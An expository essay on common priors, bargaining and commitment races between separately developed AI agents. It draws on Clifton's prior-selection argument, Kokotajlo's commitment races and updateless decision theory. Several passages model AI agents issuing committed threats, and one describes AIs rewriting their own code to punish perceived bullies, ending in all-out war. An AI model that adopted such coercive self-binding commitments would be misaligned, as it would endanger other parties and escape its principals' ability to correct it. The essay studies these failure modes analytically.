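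Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that the rationalizable actions are exactly those that players can choose in some equilibrium with different priors. They require each player's action to be best given its information, even if its prior gave that information zero probability. Their proof uses a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, and the players have different beliefs about how the mediator chooses. In the demand game, an agent told to lock believes the other was told to stay flexible, and an agent told to stay flexible believes the other was told to lock. Each agent then does best to follow its recommendation, so the mediator could tell both to lock every time and both would obey.

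Game theory still excludes some actions. Suppose an agent could also lock in a demand for only 3. It would get 3 whatever the other agent did, while staying flexible would always get it at least 4. No belief about the other agent makes demanding 3 rational, so that action isn't rationalizable under any priors. In some games this kind of reasoning leaves each player with a single action, so differences between priors don't affect the outcome. In the demand game it excludes neither of the original actions, so all four outcomes remain possible.

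Aumann gives an example in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has a safe action, and if both choose it, the first wins 1 from the second. Each also has two risky actions. If both take a risk, one wins 9 from the other, and the winner depends on whether their actions match. With different priors, each can believe it has a 2/3 chance of winning the 9. Each then expects to gain 3, which is better than playing safe, even though their gains must add up to zero. With a common prior, rational players would choose the safe actions.

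Aumann also showed that, in a broad class of two-player games that includes the demand game, players with separate priors can each expect nearly the highest payoff they could get. In the demand game, each can expect almost 6 from a resource worth 10. Agents with a common prior can't both expect that much, because the expected payoffs they calculate from that prior must add up to 10 or less.

Aumann thought that equilibrium with separate priors gave too little information to be useful, but this judgment applies to predictions based on the payoffs alone. Someone who also knew what each agent believed about the other could predict that both would lock. *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians* (Liang, 2018) takes a middle course. Its players learn from the same data in different ways but have some common understanding of which ways are possible. The common prior is the special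 case in which only one way is possible. Liang asks which actions and equilibria a theorist can still predict.

### Similar beliefs are not a common prior

Two copies of the same AI model can have different priors. Suppose each copy gives a 90% probability to the statement "my opponent will yield". "My opponent" refers to a different agent in each case, so the first copy thinks the second will yield, and the second thinks the first will yield.

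A common prior is a probability distribution over states of the world as an outside observer would describe them, with each agent identified by name. The copies disagree in those terms, because the first gives a 10% probability to the second locking, while the second knows that it will lock. If neither has private information that could explain the difference, no single prior can produce both beliefs.

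If the copies did share a prior, had no outside signal to tell them apart, followed the same rule, and each treated the other's choice as independent of its own, their only equilibrium would be for each to lock at random with probability one in five. They would then clash one time in 25, whereas copies that share only their confidence clash every time. A developer who asked both copies the question about "your opponent" would get matching answers whether or not they shared a prior. To find out, the developer would have to ask both about the same named agent.

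Agents can also hold very different beliefs even with a common prior. Each firm in the earlier example put the chance of a low-cost rival at 80% or 20%, depending on its own costs, but both figures came from one distribution. *Consistencies of Beliefs* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) accordingly interprets a common prior as consistency among the players' beliefs, and *Superconditioning* (2024) describes common priors in terms of coherence between different sets of posteriors.

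### How much small inconsistencies matter

A single clash doesn't show that the agents' priors differed. Suppose a common prior gives probability 1/19 to both agents locking and 9/19 to each outcome in which only one locks. An agent that locks is then 90% sure that the other will stay flexible, and if both lock, they have had bad luck. A long series of encounters would be better evidence. If such agents clashed much more often than one time in nine, either they weren't doing what was best by their own beliefs, or those beliefs didn't come from one accurate prior.

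Lipman's theorem about finite levels of belief also relies on replacing different priors with different information. In the earlier example of an asset worth 1 or 2, the owner gives the lower value a probability of 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3. A common prior can reproduce these beliefs with four equally likely states, two for each value. The owner can recognise one of the high-value states, and the buyer can recognise one of the low-value states. When neither of those two states occurs, the owner is left with two low-value states and one high-value state, and the buyer with one low-value state and two high-value states, so they again give the lower value probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

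The match fails at the next level, because the owner now assigns probability 1/3 to the buyer knowing that the asset is worth 1. Lipman's construction doubles the number of states with each further level, so matching a hundred levels takes 2¹⁰¹ states. The theorem doesn't apply when two agents both lock while each is certain the other will yield, because each assigns zero probability to the other locking, which the other knows it will do.

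Hellman (2007), in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, examined how often two players' beliefs fit a common prior exactly. Each player's information divides the states into cells, and the answer depends on how many cells there are. If the two players' cells together number one more than the states, a common prior can be quite ordinary. Otherwise it is extremely rare, in that an arbitrarily small change to the players' probabilities can destroy it.

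In the example of the two firms, there are four states, and each firm has two cells, one for low costs and one for high costs. In each cell, a firm has one probability for its rival's costs, making four probabilities in all. A joint distribution over four states has only three free numbers, because the four must sum to one. Four probabilities chosen separately will therefore almost never fit one distribution. If the first firm's 80% became 79% and nothing else changed, the firms would no longer have a common prior.

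Lipman reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that beliefs with a common prior lie arbitrarily close to any others, but measures closeness differently from Hellman. Lipman counts how many levels of belief match and lets the number of states grow, while Hellman keeps the states fixed and varies the probabilities. Lipman also warns that counting matching levels has drawbacks as a measure of closeness.

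If exact consistency is so rare, the size of the inconsistency matters more than whether there is one. Hellman measures it with a procedure that the game theorist Dov Samet devised. The owner estimates what the asset is worth, the buyer estimates the owner's answer, the owner estimates the buyer's estimate, and so on. A second sequence starts with the buyer. Samet proved that the players have a common prior exactly when both sequences approach the same limit for every quantity they could estimate. For Lipman's asset, the sequences stay at 4/3 and 5/3.

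Hellman showed that the limits also identify one prior for each player, and that the gap between those priors bounds how much the players can openly disagree. If both players' estimates of a quantity are common knowledge, the estimates differ by exactly the gap between the quantity's expected values under the two priors, which is 1/3 for the asset. Aumann's agreement theorem is the case in which the gap is zero.

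A similar calculation for the demand game shows how far errors in the agents' priors can raise the rate of clashes. Let x be the actual share of encounters in which both lock, and suppose that each agent's prior is wrong by at most δ about the frequency of any event. The first agent's prior then gives at least x − δ to a clash, so it must give at least 4(x − δ) to the outcome in which only the first agent locks. That outcome must actually occur at least 4x − 5δ of the time. The same holds for the outcome in which only the second agent locks. The three shares can't add up to more than 1, so

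x ≤ (1 + 10δ)/9.

With accurate priors the maximum is 1/9, as before. Errors of five percentage points raise it to 1/6, and errors of ten points raise it to 2/9. For the agents to clash every time, each prior must be wrong by at least 80 points. Small differences between priors therefore do limited damage in this game. The two confident copies, however, are each wrong by at least 90 points, because each gives at most a 10% probability to an outcome that always occurs.

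## The case that AI agents built separately will commit on clashing beliefs

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argued that developers who work separately can't count on avoiding mistakes like those of the two confident copies. One difficulty, which Clifton called the prior selection problem, is that an agent could have any of many reasonable priors, and separately built agents may end up with different ones unless their developers coordinate.

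### Releasing an agent as a move in a game

Clifton treats the release of an AI agent as a move in a game between principals, the people, companies or states on whose behalf the agents act. Each principal chooses a learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. The algorithm then acts for the principal indefinitely. Write σᵢ for principal i's algorithm, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Vᵢ for principal i's long-run payoff. The algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, for every principal i and every alternative σᵢ′,

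Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ)

Then no principal has a reason to release a different agent. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so any bad outcome in the model is a coordination failure between agents that work as intended.

Ideally, the principals would agree on a measure of overall welfare, such as the sum of their payoffs, and release agents that maximize it in equilibrium. But a repeated game has many equilibria, and two agents can each follow a sensible equilibrium strategy and still do badly because their strategies belong to different equilibria. Even agents that both aim for a fair outcome can choose different equilibria, because fairness could mean taking turns or receiving equal payoffs. In Clifton's example, taking turns gives the two players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, while equalizing their payoffs requires one outcome to occur twelve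 times for every seven times the other does.

The same thing can happen in the demand game. Two teams might each train agents against copies of themselves until the agents learn to take turns locking in the demand for 6. The first team's agents might learn that whichever one opens the conversation locks first, while the second team's learn that the one that replies does. Within either population, every agent would average 5 a round. But when one of the first team's agents opens a conversation with one of the second team's, both would lock in the first round, both would stay flexible in the second, and they would keep alternating this way, averaging 2.5 a round.

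The prior selection problem concerns what agents believe about each other's private information, such as their payoffs or technical abilities. Clifton did not expect agents from different principals to have the same priors about this information in all their dealings, or even to know one another's priors. Clifton argued that many priors may be reasonable, especially for an agent with limited computing power whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. It therefore makes sense to talk of selecting a prior, even though people don't normally choose what to believe. Beliefs about other agents' private information are also particularly hard to correct by observation.

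This is Morris's example of the two traders, with a new opponent in place of the new asset. Clifton's argument doesn't contradict Hanson's argument for common priors. Hanson's concerns what an agent should do once it learns that its prior was partly an accident, while Clifton's concerns the agents that developers will actually release, which may never have reasoned about where their priors came from. Clifton gives reasons to expect trained agents' priors to differ, but no measurement of how much they do.

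### A threat that goes wrong

Clifton illustrates the danger with two agents, a Threatener and a Target. The Threatener threatens to do something terrible unless the Target hands over some resources. A committed Threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat if the Target refuses, while an uncommitted one is bluffing. Only the Threatener knows which kind it is. If it carries out the threat, both agents get their worst outcome.

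Suppose giving in would cost the Target 2, and the threatened act would cost it 10.

1. If the Target believes with probability p that the Threatener is committed, it expects resistance to cost 10p. It gives in when this is more than 2, which means when p is above 0.2.
2. The Threatener can't observe p. It supposes that p is 0.5, in which case resistance would cost the Target 5 on average, so it expects the Target to give in.
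3. Being committed, and expecting to win, the Threatener makes the threat.
4. The Target's p is really 0.1. It expects resistance to cost only 1, so it refuses.
5. The Threatener carries out the threat, and the Target loses 10.

With a committed Threatener, there are four possible combinations:

| | Threatener supposes p is 0.1 | Threatener supposes p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Target's p is 0.1** | No threat | Threatener carries out the threat, and the Target loses 10 |
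| **Target's p is 0.5** | No threat | Target gives in and loses 2 |

The harm occurs only when the Target's belief is below its threshold for giving in and the Threatener thinks it is above.

If bluffing carries no penalty, the threat should not raise the Target's estimate of the probability that the Threatener is committed, because an uncommitted Threatener has at least as much reason to make the threat as a committed one. If bluffing carried a heavy penalty, the threat itself could push that estimate above 0.2, and the Target would give in.

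A Threatener that knows the Target's p is 0.1 makes no threat, because it knows the Target would refuse. This holds however much their priors differ, even if the Threatener thinks that half of all agents in its position are committed while the Target thinks a tenth are. But the two could share a prior of 0.1 and still end in disaster if the Threatener wrongly believed the Target's prior was 0.5. The harm in this example comes from ignorance of the other agent's prior, and a difference between priors matters only because it makes that ignorance more likely. For instance, a Threatener that assumes everyone shares its prior will be wrong whenever they don't.

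Asking the Target for its belief wouldn't help much, since a Target that is ready to give in has reason to understate its p. The Threatener could instead allow for its uncertainty about p. If it gains 2 when the Target gives in and loses 4 when it has to carry out the threat, it should threaten only when it is more than two-thirds sure the Target will give in. An agent that knew how widely developers' priors vary would often be less sure than that. The example is therefore most worrying when the Threatener is overconfident about what others believe.

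### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who summarized Clifton's essay in the Alignment Newsletter in April 2020, agreed that these are hard problems but preferred a different description, in which what an agent should do depends strongly on who its partner is. The agent may not understand its partner well, and if it misjudges its partner, it can do arbitrarily badly.

In the comments on Clifton's essay, Shah argued that choosing priors and equilibria is only part of the problem of not knowing everything about the other player. Framing the problem in terms of priors could encourage solutions that work for ideally rational agents but fail for real ones. Shah also questioned how much coordination Clifton was assuming. If the principals could coordinate completely, they might as well release a single agent. If even one of two agents knew its partner, the results should be fairly good. For example,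 with no randomness, nobody would ever carry out a threat.

The numbers above support this last point. If the Threatener knows the Target's belief, it never makes a threat the Target will refuse. If instead the Target knows whether the Threatener is committed, it gives in to real threats and ignores bluffs. Either agent's knowledge is enough to prevent the harm.

Clifton had some sympathy with the complaint about formality but thought, as Shah had mentioned, that the formal treatment helps show that the problem remains even when the agents reason perfectly. Clifton also doubted that an optimal strategy can be usefully defined without reference to what the other players do. Unlike strangers, the principals can arrange before release for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. Clifton's suggestions include agreeing on a way to set a common prior for the most dangerous encounters.

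Shah also questioned whether both agents can have complete beliefs about each other. If A has a belief about B, and B has a belief about A, then A ends up with a belief about itself, which is usually impossible. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, replied that such beliefs are well defined if the agents consider the same set of possibilities, even if they assign different probabilities to them. Clifton added that the usual way to end the regress is to specify a common prior, which somebody then has to choose.

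Shah's description fits the threat example better, since ignorance of the partner caused the harm there. But it gives developers less to act on, because an instruction to understand one's partner covers almost everything. Clifton identifies a particular quantity, the probability that the other side is committed, and developers could compare their estimates of it. Clifton also recognized the wider problem that two agents might disagree about which game they are playing, as well as about the probabilities within it.

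### Clashes between agents that share a prior

In Clifton's example, if both agents use the same probability of commitment and know that they do, the Threatener never has to carry out a threat. This is because the only uncertainty that matters is the Target's, about whether the Threatener is committed. Threats can be carried out again if the Threatener is also uncertain about the Target. Suppose both agents know that the probability of commitment is 0.3, but one Target in five is hardier and would lose only 5 from the threatened act instead of 10. An ordinary Target gives in, because it expects to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by resisting and only 2 by giving in. A hardy Target expects to lose only 1.5 by resisting, so it refuses. A Threatener that can't tell them apart, and gains 2 or loses 4 as before, expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 by making the threat. A committed Threatener therefore carries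 out one threat in five, even though everyone has the same accurate prior.

Economists have studied such clashes for decades, nearly always assuming that both sides share a common prior. Their work on commitment tactics goes back to Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A side that expects the other to bind itself may hurry to do so first, which can start a commitment race.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) gave the first formal model of these tactics. As *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the model, each side first demands a share, then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down and decides whether to do so. If the demands are incompatible and neither side backs down, there is no deal.

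*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) restates the model in a simple form. With probability 1 − q, a negotiator loses nothing by backing down. With probability q, it would lose more than the whole resource is worth, so it is stuck with its demand. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the two sides fail to agree with probability q². If q is below 1/2, every equilibrium has some chance of failure.

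To see why peaceful agreement is unstable, take a resource of 10 and let q be 1/4. Suppose both sides plan to demand 5, and one of them considers demanding 6 instead. If both turn out to be free to retreat, they do so, and under Dutta's rules they share the difference between their positions, which gives the side that asked for more 5.5. If only the other side is stuck, the one that asked for more retreats and gets 5, so it has lost nothing by trying. If only the one that asked for more is stuck, it gets 6. It loses only if both are stuck, which happens one time in 16. On average it expects

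(9/16) × 5.5 + (3/16) × 5 + (3/16) × 6 + (1/16) × 0 ≈ 5.16

This is better than 5, so an even split can't be an equilibrium. Both sides know the true value of q, and neither is overconfident.

Clashes can be much more frequent than this. In a 2008 model by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, which Dutta also discusses, both sides demand everything, and each side's commitment holds independently with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, both commitments hold 81% of the time and nobody gets anything. A common prior doesn't prevent these clashes, because the demands are so extreme.

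Dutta shows that the outcome depends on how commitment works. In one version of the model, both sides see the costs of backing down fairly precisely before deciding whether to do so, and the costs can take any value in a range that starts at zero. A larger demand then leaves the other side less to gain by conceding, so the commitment is less likely to succeed. This removes disagreement entirely if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are likely enough. In the 2008 model, by contrast, the size of the demand doesn't affect how likely the commitment is to hold.

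An AI agent might resemble either model. A program that can't accept less than a set amount is closer to a commitment device with a fixed chance of holding. An agent whose principal can step in, with some loss of reputation, is closer to Dutta's version. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, points to a similar conclusion. In its model, negotiators' power to commit depends on what they demand, and those who are familiar with each other agree at once.

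Some clashes end in a wasteful delay instead of a permanent failure. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that lapse at random. Both sides begin with incompatible commitments and settle when one lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the settlement.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) found that agreement can be delayed even when negotiators are only pretending to be committed. In their model, each side is either reasonable or obstinate, meaning it never changes its demand. Both sides know the probability that the other is obstinate. A reasonable negotiator can pretend to be obstinate, so each side may hold out, waiting for the other to concede.

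Suppose that obstinate negotiators always demand 6 out of 10, that each side has a 10% chance of being obstinate, and that delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% a month. A reasonable negotiator could get 4 immediately by conceding. It loses 0.4 a month by waiting and gains 2 if the other side concedes first, so it is willing to wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of about 20% a month. In equilibrium, each side concedes at that rate. After about eleven and a half months, any negotiator still holding out must be obstinate. A reasonable negotiator expects to get no more than the 4 it could have had on the first day.

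Abreu and Gul proved that delay and waste disappear as obstinate negotiators become extremely rare. Wolitzky notes that this result requires a rich range of obstinate demands, and that substantial delay can remain without that range.

When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule can determine whether commitments waste value. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below some threshold. If everyone must consent to a deal, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the value is wasted. No equilibrium is wasteful if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

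People do better in the laboratory than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants divided 12 euros. One proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version of the game, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. Responders asked for about half, although in theory a selfish responder would insist on 10 euros. In another version, both participants could commit at the same time, and both stayed close to an even split. By the late rounds, participants in both of these versions wasted almost nothing, while those who couldn't commit at all still lost a significant amount to rejected offers.

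Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. Whatever the reason, participants could commit safely because most had settled on the same split. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about agents that disagree about what is fair.

Agents can make incompatible commitments even when they share the same priors, but different priors can make the problem worse. *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining* (Crawford, 1980) examines a well-known theory of how rational negotiators reach a settlement, which assumes that both see the costs of disagreement in the same way. The paper shows that small departures from this assumption can drastically change the theory's conclusions, depending on whether the negotiators' priors about those costs are optimistic. The danger from a difference in beliefs therefore depends on its direction.

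### Whether more varied beliefs mean more conflict

If separate development gives agents more varied beliefs, clashes can become more common, though they don't have to. In the demand game, an agent locks in its demand for 6 when it puts the chance of the other locking below 1/5. If every agent puts that chance at 0.3, nobody locks. Suppose instead that each agent's estimate is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 0.6. The average is still 0.3, but a third of the agents are now below 1/5, so both agents in a pair lock one time in nine.

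Variety has the opposite effect if the typical agent is overconfident. If every agent puts the chance at 0.1, both always lock. Suppose instead that each agent independently has a two-thirds chance of believing 0 and a one-third chance of believing 0.3. The average belief is still 0.1, but agents at 0.3 stay flexible, so both agents lock only four times in nine.

| Probability each agent gives to the other locking | Share of agents that lock | How often both lock | Average payoff |
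|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 4.44 |
| Always 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (chance 2/3) or 0.3 (chance 1/3) | 2/3 | 4/9 | 2.78 |

In this game, only the share of agents below the threshold matters. Spreading out agents' beliefs pushes some cautious agents below it and lifts some rash agents above it.

The same variety of beliefs can reduce clashes in one negotiation and increase them in another. If the agents can lock in a demand for 7, the threshold rises to 2/5. Agents that all believe 0.3 then always clash, while those whose beliefs range from 0 to 0.6 clash only four times in nine. With a demand for 8, the threshold is 3/5, and both kinds of agents always lock in their demand.

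How often two agents clash also depends on how their beliefs are related. In the second row of the table, a third of the agents lock. If the two agents in each pair always had the same number in mind, either both would lock or neither would, and they would clash one time in three instead of one in nine. If confident agents only met cautious ones, they would never clash.

A developer who tests an agent only against copies of itself could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often it will clash with other agents. Agents that put the chance of the other locking at 0 always clash with their own copies, but not with agents that put it at 0.3, which give way and accept 4. The two teams' turn-taking agents do perfectly well against their own copies but badly against each other. Clifton concluded that developers can't judge whether an agent will behave safely without considering the other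 agents it will meet.

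## Agents that commit from their first beliefs and do not update

An agent that starts with a poor prior can usually recover by updating. If it thinks strangers are rarely stubborn but keeps meeting stubborn ones, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimate of how common they are. Experience helps an updateless agent much less. Its policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and it keeps to the plan that looked best under its prior, including any mistakes the prior caused.

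### Counterfactual mugging

The usual illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your behavior tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $1,000 only if you would have paid the $100 after heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = $450 and refusing is worth nothing, so you should bind yourself to pay if you can. But once the coin has landed heads, you can no longer win the $1,000, and paying simply loses $100. An updateful agent, which recalculates using its latest beliefs, therefore refuses. An updateless agent pays, because its prior still gives each side of the coin a probability of one half. At these stakes, paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

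Suppose one updateless agent gives heads a prior probability of 50% and another gives it 95%. If h is the prior probability of heads, a policy of paying is worth 1,000 − 1,100h, which is positive only if h is below 10/11, or about 91%. After both agents see the coin land heads, they are equally certain of the result, but the first pays and the second refuses. Aumann's agreement theorem does not help resolve this difference, because the agents already agree about how the coin landed. They act differently because of what they believed before the toss.

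An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. It takes an umbrella when it rains, because doing so was part of the best plan under its prior. When nobody else's behavior depends on the agent's plan, following the best plan leads to the same actions as updating. The actions differ when another party reacts to the plan itself, as a rival might in a negotiation between agents that can predict each other.

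### The race to commit first

In such a negotiation, learning about a rival can weaken an agent's position. Suppose an agent in the demand game plans to watch its rival and lock in the demand for 6 only if the rival hasn't already done so. This plan rules out a clash, but a rival that knows about it will lock in 6 first, leaving the agent with 4. If the rival had known that the agent would lock in 6 regardless, the rival would have given way and the agent would have got 6.

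Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents that choose purely by expected consequences have a reason to bind themselves as early as possible. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats however those threats came about. The first of two such agents to commit can therefore control much of what the other does.

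"First" here refers to what an agent knows about its rival when it commits, not to clock time. Thinking hard about a rival's likely behavior can reveal much the same information as watching it, so an agent may want to commit before it has thought very much. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and the race to commit first pressures agents to do that early too. Two agents that have never met could each have already bound themselves without knowing about the other.

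In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One decides that bullying means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

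The two standards can conflict when, for example, two agents are dividing 10 units of a resource and the second has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each agent 5, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the resource in proportion to the most each agent could get, which is 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so they receive about 6.67 and 3.33. If the first agent insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second on its Nash share, their demands add up to about 11.67, which is more than is available, and each sees the other as the bully. If they held the opposite standards, their demands would add up to only about 8.33, and both could be met.

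Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even capable AIs to commit before they are wise enough to foresee this, although they would all gain by learning more first. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo responds that this may not hold for AIs, which could make drastic commitments just by changing their own code and might care less about their reputations. Still, Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. The argument also requires that rivals can see or predict a commitment, because one they don't know about cannot deter them.

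### Chicken against an opponent that predicts

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a version of Chicken in which an updateless agent's policy depends on its prior. Two players drive towards each other, and each can either dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The opponent perfectly predicts the agent's policy and then moves first. The agent sees that move before making its own. The agent loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if it swerves after the opponent dares, and loses nothing if it dares and the opponent swerves.

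A normal opponent acts in its own interest, so it swerves if it predicts that the agent will dare whatever happens, and dares if it predicts that the agent will back down. There is also a prior probability p that the opponent is "crazy" and dares regardless.

1. If the agent's policy is always to dare, a normal opponent swerves and a crazy one crashes into it. The policy is worth (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.
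2. If the agent's policy is to swerve whenever the opponent dares, both kinds of opponent dare. The policy is worth −1.
3. Always daring is therefore better if p is below 1/10, and backing down is better if p is above 1/10.

| Agent's prior that the opponent is crazy | Expected value of always daring | Expected value of backing down | Policy the agent adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
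| 0.2 | −2 | −1 | Back down |

Suppose each agent now sees its opponent dare. The agent with the prior of 0.05 can work out that a normal opponent would have predicted its policy and swerved, so it becomes certain that this opponent is crazy. It knows that it would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by daring. It dares anyway, because always daring was the best policy under its prior.

The agent with the prior of 0.2 learns nothing from its encounters about how common crazy opponents are, because both kinds of opponent dare against an agent that backs down. If only 5% of opponents are crazy, it will keep losing 1 in every encounter when it could have lost an average of 0.5. Evidence from elsewhere might not help either. If the agent planned to start daring once it had seen enough evidence that crazy opponents are rare, opponents that wanted it to keep backing down would have a reason to hide that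 evidence.

Updatelessness does have an advantage here. An updateful agent would swerve on seeing the opponent dare. Normal opponents would predict this and always dare, so the updateful agent would lose 1 every time, even if crazy opponents were very rare.

A crazy opponent need not be irrational in the ordinary sense. Macé and colleagues include opponents that dare because they mispredicted the agent, and mention that an opponent might have committed for reasons of fairness that the agent had never considered. Another updateless agent that always dares therefore counts as crazy too. Two such agents will crash if each started with a 5% prior on meeting an opponent like itself. If half of all agents had that prior and always dared, a daring agent would lose an average of 5 per encounter. The updateless agents would keep crashing even after agents that learned from crashes had begun to swerve.

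An agent that has never thought of the crazy opponent in effect gives that opponent a probability of zero and dares. Macé and colleagues propose ways for the agent to revise its prior once it thinks of this possibility.

### Whether an agent can learn and still be firm

Ideally, an agent would learn everything it could about a rival without giving the rival any power over it. Martín Soto, who worked with Abram Demski on formal models of updatelessness, argues that no agent can fully achieve this. If an agent gathers all the information first and then decides which parts to use, a rival can still influence it through what it learns, unless that decision doesn't depend on the information, in which case the agent is just being updateless.

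An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others, for example by learning from markets and weather but ignoring a rival's threats. Soto argues that no general rule tells an agent in advance which facts are safe to learn from. Soto and Demski discussed how much this matters in the comments on one of Demski's essays. Demski suggested that an agent facing many similar decisions could update in some and not in others, getting part of each benefit. Soto replied that the tradeoff is no smaller in any single decision. The two positions are compatible, but Demski's suggestion is less useful in a negotiation where a single clash would be catastrophic.

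Soto therefore doubts that advanced AIs will all settle on the same, high degree of updatelessness, or that they will easily reach efficient bargains without falling into commitment races. Soto informally put the chance of such an outcome below 50%, and thought the evidence certainly didn't justify going above 80%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of this line of decision theory, disputes Soto's view that updateless agents have reason to avoid information. Even if all advanced AIs became equally updateless, their priors could still differ, as they do in the Chicken game.

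### Where an updateless agent's prior should come from

Because an updateless agent relies on its prior permanently, it needs a good one. Thought experiments usually supply it, for example by stipulating that the coin is fair. A real agent has to find out which situation it is in, and for that it needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange possibilities. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from learning in any useful sense. ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory.)

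Suppose an agent's prior is split evenly between living on Earth and living in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward agents with updateful policies. The agent is in fact on Earth, and somebody offers it a counterfactual mugging. However long it has lived on Earth, it refuses to pay, because under its prior the lizards' rewards outweigh what it would gain on Earth. By the same reasoning, an updateless agent could dare in every real negotiation because its prior includes an imaginary world that richly rewards daring.

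In another of Demski's examples, the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever because its prior for that toss never changes. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though some commenters would happily keep paying.

One answer could be to give an AI its developers' own prior. A broader prior would make it sacrifice real benefits for the sake of worlds its developers don't believe in, and a better-informed one would make it turn down gambles they would endorse. But people don't know their own priors in any detail. Demski imagines that developers have narrowed theirs down to two candidates, and that acting on the wrong one, even partly, would be catastrophic. They would surely want the AI to find out which is right instead of giving weight to both forever. This approach also wouldn't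 make agents from different developers compatible, because each developer would build in a different prior.

General principles don't settle the matter either, because the agent's policy depends on which principle it uses. Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference, under which the agent would give the crazy opponent a probability of 1/2 in the Chicken game and back down. They think it slightly more realistic for the agent to consider what kinds of evolutionary process might have shaped its opponents, which could easily lead to a probability below 1/10.

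Researchers also disagree about whether a correct prior exists. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists unsolved problems in updateless decision theory, which Dai originated. In the discussion that followed, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argued that the prior is subjective and that no prior does best in every possible universe. Kosoy expects there to be a correct class of priors, in which any two priors' probabilities for a hypothesis differ by at most some fixed factor. Dai had said that it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary, and considers it an open philosophical question what our priors should be.

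When two priors differ by a fixed factor, the difference matters less and less to agents that update as evidence accumulates, but it can matter permanently to updateless agents. The priors of 0.05 and 0.2 differ by a factor of four, yet they lead to opposite policies in the Chicken game. Belonging to Kosoy's class would therefore not be enough to make two updateless agents compatible.

The problem is even harder for logical facts, such as the trillionth digit of pi or what a program will do with a particular input. These have definite answers, but an agent with limited computing power has to be uncertain about them. They matter in negotiation because one AI might predict another by analyzing its code. Predicting whether an opponent would dare then partly means predicting the result of a computation.

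In Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem*, the difficulty is that learning a logical fact in effect changes an agent's aims. Before the agent knows a digit of pi, it makes trade-offs between worlds in which the digit is odd and worlds in which it is even. Once it knows the digit, it may stop caring about one set of worlds, a change its earlier self would have wanted to prevent. Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior that an agent could compute without learning new logical facts, but that would still let it work out what its policies would lead to and make use of later computations.

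Logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities with more computation, do not meet this requirement because they learn logical facts as they refine their probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists this lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles. An agent could stop the computation early and keep the probabilities it had reached, but these might be very poor. Two agents with the same data could also end up with different priors because they stopped at different points.

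### Whether training produces updateless agents

Competition could favor updateless agents, because rivals can exploit updateful ones. In the game of Chicken, normal opponents always dare against an agent they expect to back down. An agent that gives way in every dispute may eventually lose most of its resources.

Soto argues, on the other side, that an updateless agent stakes a great deal on its prior being right. Gamblers who stake everything on each favorable bet may have the highest expected wealth, but they tend to go broke. Suppose that 5% of opponents are crazy and the agent's prior is exactly right, at 0.05. If it always dares, it loses an average of 0.5 per encounter, half as much as if it always backs down. But if a crash destroys the agent, always daring gives it only a 36% chance of surviving twenty encounters, while always backing down ensures that it survives.

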